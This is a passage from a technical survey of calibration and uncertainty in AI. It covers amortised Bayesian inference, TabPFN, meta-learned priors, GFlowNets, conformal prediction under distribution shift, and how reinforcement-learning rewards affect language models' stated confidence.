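Samplawski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier models already had more than a trillion weights, about 14,000 times as many as the largest network in the table. Storing one copy of a trillion weights takes 2 terabytes, and storing thirty takes 60 terabytes. Sommer and Rügamer reply that a company able to train such a model can afford to store several copies of it. This is true, since disk space is cheap. Their proposal is mainly for mid-sized networks, and for language models they recommend sampling only adapters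 or selected parts.

Prediction is the more persistent computational burden, because every forecast requires a separate run of the network for each stored sample. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that forecasts from recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as long as those from a single network, even with the work spread over ten processor cores. They call this the main practical bottleneck and want researchers to work on compressing a large set of samples into a small one that gives nearly the same forecasts. Until such methods work well, developers can use a few samples and accept a rougher average, as the adapter methods do with four or ten.

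Critics also object that nobody can tell whether a chain in so many dimensions has reached the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer agree, and they describe sampling as an approximation that has to be justified by its predictions. The usual convergence checks don't help much, since two chains can differ in every weight and still compute the same function. For language models, Sommer and Rügamer expect the clearest benefit where the model acts as a classifier, such as sorting medical cases by urgency. They concede that the value of measuring epistemic uncertainty in open-ended writing is still unclear.

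## Neural networks trained to give Bayesian answers

Amortised inference avoids the slow forecasts of sampled networks by doing most of the computation in advance. A developer trains one network on a very large number of simulated problems, and the network then answers each new problem in a single pass. Its weights are fixed, but training pushes its outputs towards those Bayes' rule would give.

### Training on simulated problems

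For the treatment trial from the first section, the procedure is:

1. Draw a recovery rate θ from the prior, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate five patients with that recovery rate.
3. Show the network the first four outcomes, ask it for the probability that the fifth patient recovers, and adjust its weights to reduce the log loss.
4. Repeat with a new θ, millions of times.

In a million simulations, about 200,000 have exactly three recoveries among the first four patients, and in about 133,000 of those the fifth patient also recovers. The network's inputs in these 200,000 cases differ only in the order of the outcomes, which carries no information. The network therefore minimizes its average log loss by forecasting the frequency of recovery, 0.67, in all of them. This is the exact answer from the Beta formula, although the network never received θ and nobody computed p(D). A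 forecast of 0.75 would increase the average log loss by 0.025 bits per case.

The same argument works for any simulator. Write q(y | D) for the network's forecast. Among simulations that produce data D, the next outcome y follows the posterior predictive distribution p(y | D), so the average loss is

E[ −log q(y | D) ] = E[ −log p(y | D) ] + E[ KL( p(y | D) ‖ q(y | D) ) ]

The network can't change the first term on the right. The other term is zero only when the forecast equals the posterior predictive, so every reduction in loss brings the forecast closer to it on average. A network trained to predict θ instead of y approaches the posterior for the same reason. Experiments in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* fit this account. The predictions of transformers, the type of network behind language models, approached those of Bayesian estimators as the models' capacity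 grew.

Besides being fast, the method needs only a simulator, with no formula for the likelihood. But training fixes the prior, so a doctor who wants a different one generally has to train the network again. The guarantee also covers only the average over simulated data sets. If the average divergence is 0.001 nats, one simulated data set in 1,000 could still have a divergence of 1 nat. The error has no limit for data that the simulator never produces.

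### TabPFN and its made-up tables

TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, applies this method to tables. It predicts one column from the others, for example using borrowers' income and debts to predict whether they will repay. The user supplies the complete rows together with the rows to predict, and the network returns a probability for each category or a distribution over numbers. It does no training on the user's table. Researchers call networks of this kind prior-data fitted networks.

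The prior is a program that generates synthetic tables. For each table, it draws a random causal model, in which each variable is a random function of a few others plus noise, and generates rows from it. One variable becomes the column to predict. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that the original version mixed these causal models with randomly drawn Bayesian neural networks, while later versions use enriched causal models alone. Developers also added missing values, irrelevant columns and outliers. The latest version adds columns with very many categories, and tables whose test rows come from a different group than the training rows.

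The size limits below come from Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Version 3.5 appeared in September 2026 and was still the newest model in Prior Labs' *Changelog* (2026) in November.

| Version | Training rows | Columns | Network weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| 2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| 2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
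| 3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

Computation is the main obstacle to using larger tables. Above about 128,000 rows, ten times as many training rows take about a hundred times as long to process. If the software stores its work on the training rows, it can score each new row in well under a second.

On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets, TabPFN-3.5 has an Elo rating of 1866. The strongest method based on decision trees, a tuned LightGBM ensemble, has a rating of 1404. That gap corresponds to TabPFN-3.5 winning about 93% of comparisons between the two. TabPFN-3.5 took about 2 seconds per 1,000 rows, while LightGBM took about 420 seconds, most of it spent on tuning. A variant of TabPFN-3.5 that computes for longer on each table has a rating of 1910.

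By default, TabPFN-3.5 averages its predictions from eight passes over rearranged copies of the table. If the prior treats all columns alike, shuffling the columns would not change the exact posterior predictive distribution, so the fact that averaging helps shows that the network only approximates that distribution.

### TabPFN's intervals and its performance under shift

In *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) compared version 2.5 with Gaussian processes, mostly on known mathematical functions with a little noise. They scored each 95% interval by its width plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which the true value fell outside it, so lower scores are better. The table shows median widths and penalties over 20 training sets, in units of the outcome's standard deviation.

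| Function | Inputs | Training points | Gaussian process | TabPFN 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 10 | 100 | 0.111 + 0.000 | 2.270 + 0.190 |
| Wing weight | 10 | 400 | 0.026 + 0.007 | 0.082 + 0.000 |
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 0.044 + 1.523 | 0.655 + 0.001 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 400 | 1.194 + 0.394 | 0.467 + 0.033 |

The Gaussian process did far better than TabPFN on the Griewank function, which suits its prior. On the buckling problem it was badly overconfident, and its narrow intervals missed the true values by a lot. TabPFN did better there because its intervals were wider.

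For a calibrated bell-curve forecast, the penalty should average about a fifth of the interval's width. TabPFN's penalties were usually much smaller than that, so its intervals were too wide. On wing weight, they were three times as wide as the Gaussian process's and almost always contained the true value. This is plausibly because TabPFN learned from messy, noisy tables, whereas these functions are nearly noise-free. TabPFN was much faster on the larger problems. With 40 inputs and 1,600 points, it took 5 seconds on a graphics processor, while fitting a Gaussian process on an ordinary processor took 8 to 15 minutes.

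TabPFN-3.5 ranks first of 52 methods on ScoringBench, which scores whole predicted distributions. Like the log score, ScoringBench's measures depend on both how well calibrated and how informative the predictions are, so the ranking does not establish that TabPFN-3.5's 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes.

Another benchmark, BeyondArena, includes data sets with distribution shift. In some, the test rows come from a hospital or country absent from the training rows, and in others from a later period. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall, but tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks, trained separately on each table, did better on both kinds of shift. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these ensembles. Since Elo only ranks methods against each other, these results don't show how much any method's probabilities deteriorated.

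### Putting a prior into a network's starting weights

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) also trained a network on problems drawn from a prior, but their network still has to train on each new problem. Each problem was to learn a formal language, which is a set of strings that follow a rule (for example, AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on). To draw a language from the prior, they built a rule at random from a few building blocks, with short rules more probable.

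In each of 25,000 training rounds, a copy of the network trained on some strings from one language and then tried to predict others. The copy's errors were then used to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn faster. This technique is called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML).

On 56 test languages, the resulting network learned from almost as few examples as a Bayesian program that searched through rules explicitly, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many as the program. The program took between a minute and seven days per language, and the resulting network took at most five minutes. The resulting network could also learn from 8.6 million words of English spoken to children, far too much data for the Bayesian program. Its perplexity on this English, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, was 19.66, against 19.75 for an ordinary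 network. With so much data the prior made little difference, although it helped with deeply nested phrases.

Critics dispute that the network acquired a Bayesian prior. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) argued that MAML approximates inference in a hierarchical model. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) replies that this argument rests on assumptions that do not hold here, such as linear regression. It also reports that the network's predictions on new strings got worse when it was trained for longer on each language than McCoy and Griffiths had trained it. A Bayesian learner would not normally deteriorate in this way.

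The original test covered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. Well and colleagues tested much longer strings from the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network correctly predicted the end of strings with up to 38 As but failed on all longer ones. The Bayesian program had found the rule, which works at any length. The network had therefore generalised well beyond its examples without learning the rule.

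Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, propose that the network acquires useful mechanisms, such as a counter. They found that meta-training on a single well-chosen language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000, and that the training set did not need to favour simple rules. McCoy and Griffiths found that removing repetition from the building blocks made the network worse at languages that need it. This result fits both their explanation and that of Goodale and colleagues, because a network that never practised repetition would also lack the mechanism for it.

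### Teaching language models to update their beliefs

Ordinary language models behave only partly like Bayesian forecasters, although they also learn by minimising log loss, on text instead of simulations. *Everything Is Prediction* points out that their predictions depend on the order of the examples in a prompt, even when the order should not matter.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests belief updating with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. Simulated users have strong, weak or no preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. This makes 624 kinds of user, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly. The program's recommendations were right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.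 Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, stayed at 37%, barely above chance.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma on 6,240 conversations. One version learned from an assistant that always recommended the right flight, and another learned from the Bayesian program's guesses, including the wrong ones. The table gives accuracy after five rounds. The models had no training on hotels or shopping.

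| Task | Original | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Bayesian guesses can be wrong and still teach better than right answers, because they depend only on what the model has seen. Early in a conversation, the right answer also depends on preferences that nobody could know yet, so it is a noisy example. By the log-loss argument, training on an unlimited supply of right answers would also lead to the posterior predictive. The shopping result matters most for practical use, because real products have too many features for anyone to write the exact Bayesian program.

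Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed the need to write each Bayesian program by hand. Their method, Program-based Posterior Training, has four steps:

1. A language model invents a scenario, such as a tournament with a few known results, and asks questions about it, such as how strong one player is.
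2. A language model writes a probabilistic program for the scenario in Pyro.
3. MCMC or rejection sampling computes the posterior for each answer on a scale from 0 to 100.
4. A smaller language model trains on the whole posterior. If 4% of it lies around 36, the model should give the answer "36" a probability of 4%.

This produced 14,912 scenarios about sports, health care and general subjects, with 59,633 questions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on about 10,000 of the scenarios. On OpenEstimate, a separate test of numerical estimates, the average error of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights fell from 29.0 to 23.3. The next table shows the Llama model's expected calibration error on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without temperature scaling.

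| Questions | Original | Original, scaled | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.281 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.462 | 0.245 | 0.275 | 0.223 |
| HellaSwag | 0.196 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.158 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.051 |
| Winogrande | 0.289 | 0.126 | 0.094 | 0.080 |

Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, did better than the fine-tuning on three of the five sets. Using both was best on four. But scaling needs labelled questions from each set, and the fine-tuned model had seen none of these.

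Training on only the mean of each posterior worked less well, with an error of 0.216 on MMLU. Training on single simulated outcomes was also worse, although simulation can supply hundreds of times as many examples. This again suggests that a computed posterior is a better training target than raw outcomes.

On new scenarios, fine-tuning brought Llama much closer to the programs' posteriors, while Google's far stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than even the original Llama. This comparison is hard to interpret because the "correct" posterior comes from a program that a language model wrote, and Gemini may have made different assumptions about the scenario. Agreement with people is more independent evidence. Fine-tuning raised Llama's squared correlation with human judgments from 0.51 to 0.78, about the same as that of an earlier system that turned scenarios written by people into programs.

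### GFlowNets

A network can list a probability for every number from 0 to 100, but not for every possible causal graph or chain of reasoning. A GFlowNet (generative flow network) builds such an object piece by piece, and is trained to produce each object x with probability proportional to a score R(x). If the score is the prior times the likelihood, the finished objects are draws from the posterior. Given three hypotheses with scores of 1, 2 and 5, a GFlowNet should return them 12.5%, 25% and 62.5% of the time, whereas a network trained to maximise the score would always return the third.

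One common training rule, trajectory balance, requires that for every path of steps ending in x,

Z × P_F(path) = R(x) × P_B(path | x)

Here P_F is the probability that the network takes those steps, P_B is the probability of retracing them when taking x apart, and Z is a number learned during training. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. If the rule holds for every path, summing it over all paths to x gives Z × P(x) = R(x), because the retracing probabilities sum to one. The network then samples in proportion to the score, and Z is the marginal likelihood.

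Edward Hu, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have fine-tuned language models in this way to sample chains of thought, and Bengio's Scientist AI proposal would rely on similar tools.

Verifying that a trained GFlowNet samples correctly is hard because the rule has to hold on every path, and training visits very few of them. Suppose the posterior consists of two equally probable groups of hypotheses, and the network samples from only one of them. It can learn a Z half as large as the true one and satisfy the rule exactly on every path it samples, so its loss on those paths is zero even though it misses half the posterior.

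Counting how often each hypothesis appears does not help when there are billions of them, since most never appear twice. A better check is to take hypotheses from another source and test whether P(x)/R(x) is constant across them, as it should be. This would expose the missing group only if one of those hypotheses belongs to it. On small problems, researchers can list every hypothesis and compare the frequencies directly, but success there is weak evidence about problems too large to list.

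### When real data fall outside the simulations

Suppose a network learns from simulations to estimate θ from ten readings. In the simulations, θ has a standard normal prior and the noise has variance 1, so the average reading almost always lies between −4 and 4. If a real instrument then gives readings that average 20, Bayes' rule under the same model gives a posterior with mean 18.2 and standard deviation 0.30. The network might return almost anything, because its training included no averages near 20.

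The exact posterior is suspect too, because the prior had practically ruled out values near 18. MCMC would correct the network's error but leave the error in the statistical model. Qiu and colleagues also encountered a modeling error when they replaced the simulated users with 500 people. The Bayesian program assumed that choices always match preferences, but people's choices often contradicted their stated preferences. Every model became less accurate, and the exact program did worse than the language models trained on its answers.

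Developers can widen the simulations, as Prior Labs did by adding grouped tables, but this covers only the changes they think of. They can also alter the input. Prior Labs' *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows*, an update to TabPFN-3's download page, added versions for out-of-distribution data. These versions use the same network weights and change only the preprocessing, for example by squashing extreme values.

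Simulation-based calibration is cheap here, since a thousand fits take only a thousand passes through the network, but it can't detect this problem because it never uses the real data. Several other checks do use them:

- **Comparing summaries.** Many of these networks first compress the data into a few numbers. Marvin Schmitt and colleagues proposed training the network so that these numbers follow a standard bell curve in simulations, then measuring how far out the real data fall. In the example, an average of 20 lies 19 standard deviations from the centre. But a network that keeps only the average would miss a faulty instrument whose readings vary too much around the right value.
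- **Checking the weights.** One can draw values of θ from the network's answer and compute their importance weights, with that answer as the proposal. If the answer is the exact posterior, all the weights are equal. Very unequal weights reveal an error for this particular data set, and using them in the average can correct a moderate one. This requires a likelihood formula, and it tests only the network. An answer of 18.2 would pass.
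- **Holding back outcomes.** A TabPFN user already has rows with known outcomes, and can hide some of them and score the forecasts. Hiding random rows tests only familiar conditions. A hospital group that plans to use the model at a new site should hide one whole hospital at a time, and a bank should hide its most recent loans.

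## Calibrated AI without Bayesian inference

A developer can get calibrated predictions without choosing a prior or computing a posterior. One way is to adjust an ordinary model's confidence to match how often its predictions are correct on examples with known outcomes. Another is to train the model with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. Both take much less computation than sampling a posterior.

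### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a score z_k for each category k and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before the conversion:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Setting T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and setting it below 1 makes them more extreme. The developer picks the T that gives the best log score on held-out examples. The temperature in the cold posterior effect is a different quantity, which acts on the posterior over weights.

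Suppose a network's scores for "healthy" and "diseased" usually differ by 4, which makes it 98% confident, but it is right only 88% of the time. Setting T = 2 halves the difference and lowers the confidence to 88%. The same category still has the higher score, so accuracy does not change.

Fitting the single number T takes almost no computation, and in the comparisons described earlier it sometimes gave a lower ECE than a Bayesian adapter or training on computed posteriors. But if a network is overconfident about men and underconfident about women, any T that improves calibration for one group worsens it for the other. Ovadia and colleagues also found that T becomes less suitable as new data shift away from the data used to fit it.

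Developers can also prevent some overconfidence during training. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that ECE reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. They saw this in both image networks and a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on science questions. In their tests on photographs in 100 categories, focal loss, an older method that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, cut ECE from 9.2% to 1.8% but also lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 75.9%.

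### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's forecasts into ranges that contain the true value with a chosen frequency. Suppose a model forecasts a hospital's daily admissions, and the hospital wants ranges that are right on 80% of days. On nine held-out days, the forecasts missed by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 15 patients. The method takes the eighth smallest error, which is 11. If tomorrow's forecast is 20, the range is 9 to 31.

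If tomorrow resembles those nine days, its error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten errors. The probability that it ranks among the lowest eight, and so is at most 11, is 8/10. Simulation-based calibration relies on the same ranking argument. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, conformal prediction takes the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a classifier, it returns a set of labels, which *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) compares to a doctor's list of possible diagnoses.

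The guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces wide ranges. Conformal prediction could therefore correct the coverage of the earlier Poisson forecasts, whose 97% range contained only 70% of days, without replacing the Poisson model. A 95% target requires at least 19 calibration days. With only nine, the formula uses the tenth smallest error, which does not exist, so the range has to be infinite.

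The method assumes exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, but repeated measurements of the same object often do not. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) demonstrates the problem with jet engine data. When the calibration set contained readings from engines the model had trained on, the errors were unrealistically small, and 95% ranges covered only 90% of readings from new engines. Calibrating on separate engines raised coverage to 96%.

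The guaranteed coverage is also an average over cases. If 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard, a method with 90% coverage might cover all the easy cases and only half the hard ones. Coverage is averaged over calibration sets too. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this average from coverage for the set actually drawn. With calibration sets of nine hospital days and an 80% target, about one set in five produces ranges whose real coverage is below 70%. With 999 days, real coverage is almost always between 76% and 84%.

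### Coverage when the data change

In the example with easy and hard cases, coverage falls from 90% to 70% if the share of hard cases rises from 20% to 60%, even though nothing changes within either group. Wang and colleagues correct for this by training a classifier to estimate which group a new case belongs to, then giving more weight to calibration cases from that group. The correction depends on good estimates and can't help with a group absent from the calibration data.

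Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods under larger changes, using seven engineering data sets and a 95% coverage target. Under mild shift, the new data overlapped with the training data but mostly came from one end of the range, such as hotter days at a power plant. Severe shift meant conditions with little or no precedent, such as concrete older than any tested specimen or an air-quality sensor's first winter. The table shows average coverage for six of the methods. The last column shows the average width of the predicted ranges under severe shift, as a share of the outcome's full range.

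| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Severe shift | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Bayesian network, variational | 96% | 90% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal, based on a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal | 96% | 95% | 88% of the points it answered | 0.36 |

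Neither the Bayesian nor the conformal methods kept their coverage under severe shift. The conformal methods failed when their margins of error came from conditions in which the model had been accurate. For instance, decision-tree-based models trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing predicted heating needs of about 22.8 units for buildings with 40% glazing. This was the value for 25% glazing, and the true average was 25.4. Conformal ranges around these predictions covered at most 4% of the new buildings.

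The Gaussian processes did better because their ranges widened away from the training data, but the amount of widening depended on the kernel. On data from a ship's gas turbine, one kernel's ranges covered every new point but were twice as wide as the outcome's full range. Kernels with a better fit to the training data covered 80% of new points. On the heating data, the same change of kernel raised coverage from 8% to 48%. As in the earlier comparison of four priors, the training data could not show which kernel would extrapolate well.

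Even when a shift in the data is easy to detect, the resulting loss of coverage can be hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, with a coverage target of 90%. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but the drop in coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Models that relied heavily on a single input generally lost the most coverage, although one of them lost almost none.

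### The cost of adapting to shift

Weighted conformal prediction counts a calibration error more heavily if similar inputs are more common in the new data than in the calibration data. If hot days are three times as common as before, each hot day's error counts three times. The method also gives the new case a weight and treats its unknown error as infinite. With an 80% target, the range becomes infinite whenever the new case has more than a fifth of the total weight, which in practice means the method abstains.

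In Lawal and colleagues' tests, the method abstained on 85% of points under severe shift. Abstaining is sensible when no calibration case resembles the new one, but it is not a complete safeguard. On the concrete data, the method answered only 3% of cases, and its ranges contained the true value in just 67% of those. A shortage of relevant calibration cases caused the abstentions, and better estimates of the weights would not have reduced them. Under mild shift, where the researchers could calculate the exact weights, the method abstained on 28% of points with those weights and 26% with estimated ones.

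Weighting also assumes that only the inputs have changed. If bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, last year's results are a poor guide to how similar patients will respond now, and no weighting of the model's errors on last year's patients restores the guarantee.

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, handles such changes by adjusting the coverage level it aims for after each outcome. If the goal is 90% coverage, each miss raises that level nine times as much as each hit lowers it. The adjustments balance when one forecast in ten misses, so long-run coverage approaches 90% however the data change. The method has to observe the outcomes, and it can reach its goal with prediction sets too large to be useful. Lee found that it restored coverage after the pandemic began, but its prediction sets were much less informative.

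Other methods have similar drawbacks. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calibrates a model on new, unlabelled data by using the model's predictions as labels. This reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. Long and colleagues analyse methods that add a safety margin for shift, which require a known limit on how much the data can change. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) puts a band around the whole forecast distribution and allows for errors in the estimated weights. The band widens under stronger shift and narrows with more data.

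### How reinforcement learning affects calibration

Language models first learn to predict text by minimising log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. Developers then often use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes answer A 60% likely to be right and answer B 40% likely. If the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% if it always answers A. The reward therefore pushes the probability of saying A towards 100%, and that probability no longer indicates how likely A is to be right.

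*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Training on mathematics with a reward for correctness raised the model's average confidence from 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured as ECE over only the groups where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.31 to 0.36.

The reward also gives a model no reason to express doubt in words. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked a 7-billion-weight model to state its confidence after each answer. After training with a correctness reward, it answered 63% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.37. These figures add up to 100%, so the model must have claimed almost complete certainty nearly every time. When other software filters answers by stated confidence, such confident errors pass through, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*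 (2026) points out.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward to

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The term (q − c)² is the Brier score, which, like the log score, is best on average when the forecaster states the true probability. If an answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

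The log score would not work in this formula. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0, which is better.

The researchers trained the model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create real uncertainty. They then tested the model on six unfamiliar sets of questions.

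| Reward | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions it was still the best method, but it left a large average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

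Researchers disagree about whether improving calibration reduces accuracy. The p² argument describes the best possible model, while Ma and colleagues analyse the training steps towards it. They prove that if an overconfident model tends to be more confident when it is right, the changes that improve its calibration work against those that improve its accuracy. To avoid this conflict, they reward the words of the answer only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration. On five sets of mathematics problems, this cut the average ECE from 0.44 to 0.13 and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning, while training with the combined reward gave lower accuracy. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives conditions under which a single reward can encourage both accuracy and calibration.

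This difficulty disappears when the answer is itself a probability. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. They gave the model only articles published before a cutoff date and used the score of its forecast as the reward. On 965 held-out questions, training with the log score cut the ECE from 0.110 to 0.043, and training with the Brier score cut it to 0.057. A rule that mainly rewards accuracy near 50% cut it only to 0.095. All these rules favour honest probabilities in theory, but they give different learning signals in a short training run.

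Most of the improvement was in calibration. With the log score, the AUROC rose only from 0.725 to 0.741, so the model had mainly learned to state better probabilities for what it could already judge.

### Where leading models stand in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for leading models, based on factual questions that a model may decline to answer. In late 2026 the rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The rate can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

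Artificial Analysis (2025) defines the rate as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions. It shows how often a model guesses when it fails to give a correct answer, but it does not use stated probabilities, so it can't measure calibration. Imagine two models that each get 1,000 questions:

- One answers every question with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never abstains.
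- The other answers only 100 questions, with 99% confidence, and gets 60 right. It is badly overconfident, but its rate is only 4%, or 40 out of 940.

The firm's overall index comes closer to testing confidence because it penalises wrong answers but not abstentions (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The index therefore depends on whether a model can separate answers that are more than 50% likely to be right from those that are less likely, but not on whether it can separate 80% from 95%.

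Forecasting contests score probabilities. In its summer 2026 round, the forecasting site Metaculus compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 round, but a year before that it was 20 points. A point is roughly a hundredth of a unit of log score, so a 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did. In summer 2026, the difference was about 0.3%.

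ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI models with elite human forecasters, gave a similar result in July 2026. Its publishers' post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, notes that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the margins of error overlap. These contests show that systems built on language models can produce competitive probabilities without computing a posterior. However, their scores do not measure calibration alone, because they also reward knowledge, and good forecasts of news events do not establish that a model can detect errors in its medical or legal answers.

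### What each method guarantees

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumption | Main cost | Identifies epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian inference | Calibrated probabilities, on average over the prior | The prior and likelihood describe how cases arise | Infeasible for large networks | Yes |
| Temperature scaling | None | New data resemble the held-out data | A set of labelled examples | No |
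| Conformal prediction | Chosen coverage, on average over cases | Exchangeability | Labelled examples; wide ranges if the model is poor | No |
| Weighted conformal | Chosen coverage, on average over new cases | Only the inputs change, and the weights are right | Frequent abstention | Partly, by abstaining far from the data |
| Adaptive conformal | Chosen coverage in the long run | Outcomes arrive | Sets that may become uninformative | No |
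| Scoring-rule training | Honest probabilities for an ideal learner | Ample data and successful training | A training run on questions with known answers | No |

For familiar data with many known outcomes, methods that need less computation than Bayesian inference are hard to outperform. They can guarantee coverage or reduce calibration error without a correct prior or likelihood, and developers can use them with very large networks.

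Conformal prediction and training with scoring rules are less useful for deciding what to do about uncertainty. A conformal range for tomorrow's admissions may be wide because admissions vary randomly or because the model has seen few similar days. More data would narrow the range only in the second case. A single probability from a model trained with a scoring rule is ambiguous in the same way.

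All of these alternatives also need outcomes to calibrate against. In the treatment trial, the doctor wanted the probability that a drug helps more than half of all patients. Nobody observes a drug's true recovery rate, so she has no record of past errors on that question to rank or correct. A posterior gives her that probability, but its reliability depends on the prior and likelihood.

Developers can combine conformal prediction with a Bayesian model. Lawal and colleagues tested a conformal method that divides each calibration error by the standard deviation a Gaussian process predicted, so its ranges are wider where the process is more uncertain. Under mild shift, these ranges covered 90% of cases in the worst-covered subgroup, compared with 79% for both the unadjusted Gaussian process and conformal ranges of constant width.

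## Language models that write probabilistic programs

A doctor needs a prior and a likelihood to compute the probability that a drug helps more than half of all patients. Until recently, she needed someone with statistical training to write them. A language model can now draft both as a probabilistic program from a description in ordinary English. It supplies general knowledge, such as which quantities matter and how they affect one another. An inference engine then computes the probabilities that follow from the program and the data.

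Language models wrote such programs for the grid-world agents described earlier and for training smaller models on computed posteriors. A language model can also write one to answer a user's question directly.

### One question, from text to posterior

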